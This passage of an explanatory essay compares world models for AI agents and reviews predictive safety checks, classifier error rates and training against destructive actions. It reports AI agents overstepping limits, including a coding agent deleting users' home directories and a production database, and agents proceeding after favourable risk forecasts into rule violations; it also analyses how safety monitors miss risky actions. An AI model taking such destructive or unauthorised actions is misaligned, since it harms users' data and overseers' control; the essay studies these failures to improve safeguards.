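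*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports a separate set of pass-or-fail checks that is more informative about irreversible actions. On terminals, the larger model passed 77.7 per cent of the checks on whether it reproduced errors, such as the one caused by trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. It passed only 51.2 per cent of those on whether its predictions reflected earlier changes, such as what an agent had written to a file many steps before. A world model that loses track of earlier changes will also predict later steps as if deleted files still existed. The best model on these checks, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56.1 per cent. The checks select predictions that depend on earlier changes, so accuracy on ordinary commands should be higher.

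The same models can sometimes follow a long chain of causes. In one example, the agent tried to read a response from a web server on its own machine. The model worked out that a required program was missing, so the server had never started and the request had returned nothing. It predicted that the next program would fail because its input was empty, and predicted the error message. Similar reasoning could connect deleting a folder with a database that later fails to start.

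In terminal tasks, the Qwen Team looked at the steps where a language-model agent explicitly stated, as part of its reasoning, what it expected to happen. These predictions matched the real result 69.9 per cent of the time before the agent was trained as a world model and 78.3 per cent afterwards, so about one in five was still wrong.

The Qwen Team also found that simulated training depends on a detailed starting state. An agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 software applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after ordinary training in the simulator. It rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and instructions on how to respond. The second version also included deliberate difficulties, such as intermittent errors, so the extra information was not the only difference.

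### How well physical world models predict

Researchers usually test physical world models by checking whether a person or a robot can do something useful with the predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Minecraft is software, but Dreamer 4 predicts only images from mouse and keyboard input, much as a robot's world model might predict camera images from motor commands.

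A human player tried 16 tasks inside each world model, including building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 avoided this, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blurred or changed. A separate numerical test compared predicted images with real ones over just 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play.

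Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent without practice in the real game. It first learned to imitate the recorded players, then improved by reinforcement learning on Dreamer 4's predictions. It obtained a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions, in 0.7 per cent of hour-long games. With reinforcement learning, the agent reached earlier milestones more often than with imitation alone, so a world model with a short memory can still help an agent with long tasks. They also trained Dreamer 4 on video of robots, and it produced realistic predictions of a robot picking up objects and turning over a bowl. They presented these predictions as examples and did not report an error rate.

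*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on real robot arms. According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), the underlying model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. A second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, cut into four-second clips, to learn how a robot's movements change the camera's view. The model predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than an image.

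The software compares many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It carries out only the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. The arm ended within 4 cm of its target in all three reaching tasks, which took place in laboratories that did not appear in the robot videos. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data.

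Replanning after each movement lets the robot correct small errors before they add up, but it does not help with irreversible actions. If an agent's first command deletes the only copy of a database, the agent will observe the mistake too late to undo it.

For comparison, the same study adapted Cosmos, a model that had learned from 20 million hours of video to generate realistic scenes. It had trouble using the information in the current image until the researchers changed its training. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) says that general video models do not capture the physics of robots well and that specialised ones do not transfer to other robots. Its model is meant to solve this by covering robot arms, cars and indoor navigation together, with actions written as instructions in ordinary language. But a realistic video can still be wrong about whether a gripper has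 closed on an object, which is the kind of false success that *WoVR* warns about.

These results are not on the same scale as the scores for text-based models:

| World model | What the test measures | How far ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' trained models | Exact text; success on replay | One response; a whole task | Open-ended environments and unfamiliar agents |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Judge's comparison with the real output | One response after a long history | Keeping track of earlier changes |
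| Dreamer 4 | Tasks a person can complete | Long tasks, with a 9.6-second memory | Unclear or changing inventory items |
| V-JEPA 2 | Distance from the target | A few movements, with a new plan after each | Large movements |

The tests reported 99.9 per cent exact match, 14 completed tasks and an error of 4 cm, which cannot be converted into a common unit. A fair comparison would measure the share of risky actions each world model detects at the same rate of false alarms, but none of these tests did so.

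### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

V-JEPA 2 is based on ideas from Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun argues that animals and infants learn much of what they know about the world by observing it, and that much of this knowledge never appears in text. A language model may have read that a falling glass can break, but its understanding is shallow because it has no experience of falling objects. On this view, a world model should learn mainly from sensory data such as video.

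LeCun also argues that a world model should not predict every detail. A car's world model has to predict where the other cars will go, but it can ignore the movement of each leaf on roadside trees. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* describes this family of designs as learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant.

Researchers who build text-based world models agree that agents need to predict the results of their actions, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites LeCun's work to support this. Many environments for language-model agents consist of text. A terminal, for example, returns characters, so a text-based world model receives the same information as the agent. Li and colleagues treat text as a controlled starting point and expect world models to extend to images and bodies later.

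The evidence partly supports both sides. Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest average score on text environments, but four models that had also learned from images did better on phones, browsers and desktop computers. The Qwen Team attributes their advantage to that visual training, even though the test presented every screen as text. LeCun's first argument therefore seems to apply to screens as well as robots, but it is weaker for shell commands, because video would not teach a model whether a storage volume also contains its backups.

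The second argument does apply to text, because a command's output contains many details that don't matter. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* rewards an agent when its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real response. On ALFWorld, this raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent. Training the same agent to reproduce the exact text instead lowered the rate to 2.8 per cent. However, deciding which details to ignore is harder on a server than on a road, because a single file name may determine whether a deletion is harmless.

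### How the environments differ

A small change to a robot's movement usually has a small effect. *V-JEPA 2* reports that the predicted distance to the goal changed fairly smoothly as the researchers varied a movement, and was lowest near the correct one. The robot can therefore learn from near misses. By contrast, one extra space can make a shell command far more destructive. In a typical Linux shell, "rm -r build*" deletes everything in the folder whose name begins with "build", while "rm -r build *" also deletes every other visible item. A world model trained on thousands of safe commands like the first may wrongly predict the same result for the second.

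The contrast is only partial, because small physical changes can also have large effects. Moving a glass one centimetre closer to the edge of a table can make it fall and break. A text-based world model also receives every character of the command, while a camera may show the table's edge unclearly.

A robot's camera shows much of what matters, such as walls and people, though not the weight of a closed box. On a server, much of what matters is hidden until someone looks it up, including permissions, variable values and backup locations. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's token had more authority than its owner knew, and the backups were on the volume the agent deleted. An agent can often check such facts with a few read-only commands, whereas a robot may have to move or touch something to learn what its camera doesn't show.

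Text is also compact, so a text-based world model can work with a much longer history. Qwen-AgentWorld learned from histories of up to 256,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while Dreamer 4 works from the last 9.6 seconds of video. But a long history does not guarantee that the model will track the current state correctly, as the weak results on earlier changes show.

Relevant training examples are harder to find for text-based world models than for physical ones. Ordinary video contains many examples of objects falling and colliding, and the same physical laws apply in all of them. Records of ordinary computer work contain few destroyed databases, and companies have reasons not to publish records of those they have. Some methods also select successful runs, which are unlikely to contain many disasters. Long and colleagues built their references for terminals, ALFWorld and the three business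 systems from such runs.

Serious robot accidents are also rare in recordings, and SafeDojo obtained its collisions from a simulator. Language models can also learn about computer failures from manuals, forums and incident reports. A model's training data may include many warnings that dropping a database table destroys its contents, but no log of this happening. Such text is less useful for learning how a particular company has arranged its backups.

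Physical laws stay the same, but software can change with every release. Railway, for example, now delays deletions. A world model trained on old logs might penalise a deletion that people can now undo, or allow one that a new version has made permanent.

Robots change too, as parts wear out or an owner fits a new gripper. But developers often describe software changes in release notes, which a language model can read before making a prediction. A system like Trace2Env can also update its reference without retraining the language model. A useful reference for a new version may not require much data, since Trace2Env had at most 36 recorded runs to work from, though its terminal score was still rising at that point.

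Digital systems are often deterministic. Two servers in the same state that receive the same command usually produce the same result, apart from details such as timestamps and process IDs. A program can then check whether a prediction was right, as in the pass-or-fail tests for Qwen-AgentWorld. Developers can also save the complete state of many digital systems and restore it later, which nobody can do with a room full of people and objects.

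### Running a copy instead

If a designer can copy a system, the most reliable way to predict an action may be to carry it out in the copy. For the disk example, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The software makes a disposable copy of the server, including its files and running programs.
2. The agent's proposed command runs in the copy.
3. A checker compares the copy's state before and after, and tests whether a usable copy of the customer database remains.
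4. If none remains, the training software applies the penalty.
5. The software discards the copy.

This method needs no learned model of the server. It detects changes that produce no output, and it handles the extra space in "rm -r build *" correctly because a real shell interprets the command. The checker still needs a definition of a violation, and harm that appears only weeks later may not show up while the copy is running.

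Researchers already build such environments on a large scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* mentions Agent-World, which has nearly 2,000 of them, and credits this approach with predictable behaviour and results that software can check. Long and colleagues describe Terminal-Universe, which reconstructs working terminals from recordings of agents. They note that the recordings may lack details needed to rebuild a complex system, and that a company's internal software may depend on code or data that outsiders cannot get.

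The copy must also include everything that determines the harm. A copy of the PocketOS server without Railway's storage service would not have shown that deleting a volume also removed its backups. The copy must not contain anything that would let the agent affect the live system, such as the token the PocketOS agent found.

A learned simulator can have advantages even when the real environment is available. The Qwen Team trained one agent with a live search engine and another with a simulated one designed to leave full answers out of its search results. After 60 training steps, the agent trained with the simulator scored 50.3 on a test of real searches, while the other scored 45.6. The simulator-trained agent had learned to open pages instead of relying on the short summaries. A designer could similarly tell a simulator to make backups fail without warning. But the designer could also damage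 a backup in a disposable copy of the server, where everything else would still behave as it does in reality.

For shell commands, running the command in a disposable copy of the system is therefore usually more accurate than predicting its effects with a learned world model. The world model may still be worthwhile when copying is too slow or expensive, or when the data are too sensitive to duplicate. As future work, the Qwen Team suggests software that chooses between the real environment and the world model for each request. The designer of a server agent could run read-only commands on the live system and deletions in a disposable copy, and use the world model only to predict what neither can show.

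Payments and messages have effects outside the software that a developer can copy. For a payment, the developer can run a copy of the program, but not of the bank behind it or the person who receives the money. The program's immediate reply may be easy to predict, as the scores on small business systems suggest. But a world model can predict the confirmation message correctly and still be wrong about whether the recipient will return a mistaken payment. A rule that penalises any payment to someone the user has not approved does not require that prediction.

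## Whether predictions make agents act more safely

In experiments that gave predictions to agents as they worked, checks that could block an action made the agents safer in digital tasks, but sometimes reduced the number of tasks they completed. Advice that the agents could ignore had little effect. Even an accurate predictor can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because destructive actions are rare.

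### Checking a purchase before making it

In WebShop, the simulated online shop, the task ends at checkout, so an agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues therefore used their trained world model to check purchases before the agent paid. If the model predicted that a purchase would complete the task, the agent went ahead with it. Otherwise the agent kept shopping. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with different limits on the number of checks.

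| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents did better with checks than without, but most of the gains are small. GPT-4o rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent. Those scores are consistent with a test of about 109 tasks, in which case the rise would amount to about six more correct purchases.

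Allowing more checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with up to two checks but only 7.9 with up to fifty. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks adding to the agent's history and changing its behaviour, which makes the world model's predictions less reliable. Repeated checks also give the world model more chances to approve a bad purchase. If it wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

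The experiment measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they avoided harm. Buying the wrong item and buying nothing both count as failure, although only the wrong purchase costs the user money. The check also tests for success rather than violations, so it would approve deleting the backup in the disk example.

### Optional advice and binding checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured safety directly at three levels of world-model involvement. At the lowest level, the agent worked without predictions. With optional advice, the agent could ask the world model about a planned action and could ignore the answer. With a binding check, the software blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high and returned an explanation, so that the agent could propose another. The world model described consequences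 in words, as SafePred's does, and by default was the same language model as the agent.

The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents stay within limits on the tools, files and information they may use. An agent that breaks no limits has a safety score of 100, and violations lower it. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, a simulator in which an agent might have to clean an electric fan without risking a shock. Each cell below gives the result with no prediction, then with advice, then with a binding check.

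| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks: completed with confirmed safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

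On digital tasks, the binding check raised the safety score of all four agents. GLM gained the most, 10.1 points, but its task completion fell by 8.4 points. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.8 points in safety and lost 4.7 in task completion. Gemini's safety gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance, since Qwen's score varied by 2 points across three baselines without predictions (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8).

On household tasks, only Gemini clearly became safer. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the direction of the change depends on the measure. The binding check lowered its confirmed safe completions by 1.5 points, but raised them by 2.2 points if tasks with an undetermined safety result are left out. The check also more than doubled the share of its actions that failed to execute, from 6.1 to 12.7 per cent.

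The trade-off between safety and task completion remained when a different language model made the predictions. With Gemini-3.7-Flash checking its actions on digital tasks, Qwen gained 2.7 points in safety and lost 1.1 in completion. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gained 3.7 and lost 2.5. Advice from either model lowered Qwen's safety score.

The binding check also increased average token use per task 6.3-fold on digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000, and 3.2-fold on household tasks. The extra tokens went to predictions, to repeating the history and rules for each prediction, and to revising blocked actions. Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard to avoid much of this extra token use.

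When advice from the world model was optional, agents asked for it in only 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks and at most 16 per cent of household tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for it on household tasks, yet its safe completions fell from 27.5 to 22.0 per cent when advice was available. Either the mention of the tool affected its behaviour or differences of this size can arise by chance.

When agents did ask for advice on digital tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the agent. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission to proceed. In one task, an agent asked for advice before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. It received a risk score of zero and filed the report, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access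 rule.

### Why the binding checks worked

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering the binding check's feedback on digital tasks. Four of their five alterations kept the judgement of whether an action was risky but deleted the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or empty filler. With unrelated text, Qwen's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real explanations, at 88.6, but its completion score was 10.5 points lower, at 71.9.

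A blocked action does no harm regardless of the explanation, so most of Qwen's improvement in safety probably came from the blocking. The explanation seems to have mainly helped Qwen find another way to finish the task. Deleting or garbling the explanation, or replacing it with unrelated text, raised GLM's safety score and lowered its completion score, but lowered both scores for Gemini.

The fifth alteration reversed the world model's prediction, so the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Another test replaced the prediction with the result of running the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

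| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed check produced the highest safety scores because the agents accomplished almost nothing and so broke few rules. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the agent also finishes its work. Qwen with normal predictions did fairly well by that standard, gaining 8.3 points in safety and losing only 1.2 in completion. A check that blocked the same number of actions at random would have shown how much of this gain came from doing less, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

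Compared with ordinary predictions, sandbox results made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, but they raised Gemini's safety score by 10.2 points and its completion score slightly. Better information can therefore help some agents a great deal, though all three still committed violations. A sandbox tests one action at a time, and its checks may not cover every rule that the final evaluation applies.

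In one household task, a correct warning failed to prevent a violation. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model's risk estimate was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output still mentioned the live strip. The software allowed the action, and the agent failed the safety check.

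### Rare accidents and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Each predictor used the history and the planned action to judge whether that action, or a specified later one, would break a rule. The tests looked up to six actions ahead for digital tasks and up to three for household tasks. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, and risk recall is the share of risky actions that the predictor correctly identifies.

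Many predictors had good accuracy but weak risk recall. Recall was often worse beyond the first action, but it stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained as a world model, when that model judged later actions directly instead of predicting each step in between. For Qwen3.5-27B at six actions ahead, predicting each step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly, so choosing the more accurate method would have meant missing more risks.

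Recall declines with distance partly because of how the test is designed. In one illustration, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes it with personal details that it should have removed. To flag the publication at the first step, a predictor has to predict that the agent will leave those details in. A check that runs before every action can still flag the problem just before publication. Weak long-range recall matters more for harm that follows without any further mistake by the agent, such as a scheduled payment that nobody can cancel.

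A predictor can be highly accurate and still miss destructive actions, because they are rare. If 1 in every 1,000 actions is destructive, a predictor that approves everything is 99.9 per cent accurate but has a risk recall of zero, meaning it catches none of the destructive actions.

Now suppose a predictor has a risk recall of 95 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. It flags 95 of the 100 destructive actions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,094 alarms are correct. Its overall accuracy is 99.0 per cent, lower than that of the predictor that approves everything. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 harmless actions.

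Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real system, a classifier that reviews a coding agent's commands without using a world model. A fast first stage flags suspicious commands, and a slower second stage rechecks them. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

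| Predictor | Destructive actions caught, of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93 | 8,492 |
| Anthropic's full system | 83 | 400 |

The real proportion of destructive actions is unknown. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified about a million tool calls and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible, including emails to customers. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones. The example assumes that 100 of these are destructive, which is probably too many for ordinary work. If only 10 were destructive, the predictor with 95 per cent recall would catch nine or ten and still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

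The effect of a false alarm depends on how the software handles it. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually needs one more attempt, and the software prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Sending every alarm to a person works less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests rejected only about 5 per cent.

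In training, a false alarm penalises a harmless action. If false alarms are random, a rate of 1 per cent lowers the value of each harmless action by an average of only 0.01λ, where λ is the penalty. But if they are concentrated in one kind of action, the agent learns to avoid that kind altogether. A designer therefore needs the false-alarm rate for each kind of action as well as the overall rate.

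Better predictions would not prevent every missed alarm, because even a perfect forecast of an action's effects does not show whether the user approved it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

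### Agents that ignore what they could know

Qwen's and GPT-5.6-Terra's limited use of advice fits an earlier result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered predictions to nine models that process both images and text. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct and any failure came from how the agents used them.

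Average success fell for six of the nine agents, by 4 to 8 percentage points. It rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and stayed the same for the other agent. GPT-5 consulted the copy in only 21 per cent of tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in nearly all of them, and its success fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Success fell further when agents had to simulate each action before taking it.

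Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated simulations without making progress or misinterpreted the results. Many also used the world model to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. But their procedure may exaggerate the problem, because simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so each simulation leaves the agent fewer real steps to finish the task.

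Predictions sometimes helped on tasks where mistakes can be permanent. With them, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban. Other agents did worse on the lake with predictions, including the largest Qwen model, whose success rate fell from 61 to 45 per cent.

An agent may also fail to act on a danger it already recognises. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 328 simulated runs that contained a risky action. In one scenario, similar to the disk example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

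Tang and colleagues gave each model three tests on these runs. They asked it whether a short description of the action showed a risk, then whether the full record did, and finally had it take over the run just before the risky action. They repeated the last test with safety instructions in the prompt, and again with a separate check in which the same language model summarised the situation, reviewed the proposed action and returned any objections. The table shows the percentage of runs that each of four models passed.

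| Model | Recognised the risk in a description | Recognised it in the full record | Acted safely | With safety instructions | With a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

Agents do recognise dangers more often than they avoid them, but the gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every run in the recognition tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The runs also came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and only the highest safety mark counted as a pass. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave better. In Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, for instance, one agent switched off the electric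 fan before cleaning it, even though it had no outside prediction to guide it.

The separate check taught the models nothing new, but it raised the average rate of safe behaviour across eight models from 14 to 69 per cent. The agents' helpfulness scores also rose. For familiar dangers, making the model stop and judge its own proposal may therefore matter more than giving it a forecast. A world model can add more when the danger depends on facts the agent has not considered, such as whether a storage volume also holds its own backups.

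### Whether training could close the gap

The agents in these experiments received predictions through a prompt and had not been trained to use them. Qian and colleagues argue that such training is necessary, and suggest rewarding an agent for consulting the world model at useful moments and asking it varied questions. Because this reward could lead the agent to make pointless calls, they would also penalise repetition and start the training from examples of good use. Tang and colleagues suspect that models learn safe behaviour mainly from conversations and need similar training on simulated tasks that involve tools.

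Xiong and colleagues trained a guard model to forecast a run before judging it, and their results provide some evidence that forecasts are more useful when training connects them to the decision. The model was rewarded partly for forecasts that matched what really happened and partly for forecasts that led to a correct judgement. Averaged over three benchmarks, harm got through at a rate of 7.2 per cent with this training, compared with 14.9 per cent without any forecasting. When they trained forecasting and judgement separately, the rate was 25.4 per cent.

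This result concerns a guard that blocks actions, and the agent itself learned nothing. Early prediction remained difficult after training. When the guard could see only the first quarter of each run, it let harm through at a rate of 28.0 per cent.

The penalty method avoids some of these difficulties because the agent does not have to read the prediction. The training software converts it into a lower reward, so the agent cannot ignore a warning, misread it or take a favourable forecast as permission. The predictor's mistakes still affect the reward, and a penalised agent can reach a high safety score by doing very little, as the agents did with the reversed check.

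Tang and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging for this method. If an agent already knows that deleting unchecked files is dangerous, the penalty only has to make it act on that knowledge, which is probably easier than teaching it about each danger. The agent would still have to learn to look up what it cannot know in advance, such as where a company keeps its backups.

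## Training language models against destructive actions

OpenAI has trained its coding agents not to undo changes that a user makes while they work. This training adjusts the agent's weights, as the penalty method would, but OpenAI does not mention a world model in its descriptions of the training. In July 2026 one of these agents deleted users' home directories, a kind of accident that OpenAI's descriptions do not cover. Other researchers have trained language models to predict consequences or to refuse dangerous actions, but no published experiment appears to have penalised a language-model agent during training for irreversible harm predicted by a learned text-based world model.

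### Training with a simulated user

A coding agent often works on files that its user is editing at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. A request to "reset the branch", for instance, can lead an agent to run a Git command that discards all uncommitted changes, including the user's.

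OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning. While the agent worked on its task, this user made edits that conflicted with the agent's own. The agent earned extra reward if it did not revert the user's edits.

A reward for avoiding a violation can have the same effect as a penalty for committing one. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward of rollouts that preserve the edits creates the same gap between the two kinds of rollout as subtracting 0.5 from those that destroy them. A training method that compares each rollout's reward with its group's average would make the same update in either case.

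The larger difference from the full proposal is that this training doesn't require predicting the harm. The agent can overwrite the edits during training because no real person loses any work, and software can then check the files for whether the edits survived.

OpenAI also built a test of whether an agent preserves a user's changes. The first four scores below come from the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and the last two from the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

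| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Simulated user in training, extra instructions in the prompt |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Further training on reverting only the agent's own changes |

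These scores don't show how much the training helped. The score had already risen by 4 points before any of these cards described the simulated user, and it rose by 5 more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also differed from its predecessor in other ways. The largest rise, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had by then also added instructions to the Codex software for the agent to discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing. None of the cards compares one model with and without the training, which would separate these effects.

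In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the improvement but pointed out that, with a score of 88 per cent, the agent still failed to avoid the destructive action in 12 per cent of cases. That is not the failure rate in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke such conflicts.

A harder test suggests that the agents had learned a fairly narrow skill. After a long session, the agent had to undo all its own changes while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8 per cent of cases, despite scoring 0.88 on the ordinary test, and GPT-5.2-Codex did so in 18 per cent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking specifically for this situation. It preserved the user's work in 53 per cent of cases but reverted its own changes perfectly in only 18 per cent.

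With the next generation, OpenAI tried to move more of the protection from the prompt into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models had relied on additional cautious instructions, whereas the company trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without them. It compares the three new models with GPT-5.5:

| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided overwriting data and did the task correctly |
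|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column is more useful because an agent that does very little will also overwrite very little. Sol, the most capable of the three, protected the data but got the task wrong in 39 per cent of cases. Its avoidance score was also 5 points below GPT-5.5's. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards", but approved of the move away from prompting.

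### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

OpenAI published that card on 9 July 2026. Within about a week, developers reported that Sol had destroyed their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac after the agent ran "rm -rf", a command that deletes files without moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos, a software developer, lost the contents of a live production database, and the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Another developer, Kudish, recovered the lost data from backups.

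Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the most common cause was that the agent tried to redefine $HOME to set up a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In a Unix shell, $HOME stands for the path of the user's home directory, which usually holds most of that person's documents, code and settings. Many programs write files there. To avoid clutter, a programmer can point the variable at an empty folder, run the program and delete the folder afterwards. Deleting $HOME is safe only while the variable points to the temporary folder. Sottiaux did not publish the exact commands, but one way to delete the real home directory by mistake is to change the variable in one shell and run the deletion in another, where it still has its original value.

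Sottiaux added that the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the machine, with neither the sandbox nor auto review switched on. This left the agent's own behaviour as the main safeguard. Auto review checks risky actions before they run. The default sandbox lets Codex edit files only in the current workspace, so it would normally have prevented the loss of a whole home directory.

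This explanation fits the case of Shumer, who had enabled full access, but not that of Lemos, where the agent's error did not involve $HOME and the loss came from tests that cleared database tables. A sandbox that blocked network access might still have stopped those tests from reaching a remote database.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes a report that OpenAI considered such incidents rare. Calculating a rate from the handful of reports would require the number of sessions that ran with full access.

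The first fixes were mostly changes to the software around the model. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists revised standing instructions, steps to guide users towards safer permission settings, and additional safeguards. Sottiaux said the behaviour was undesirable even when a user had deliberately turned the protections off.

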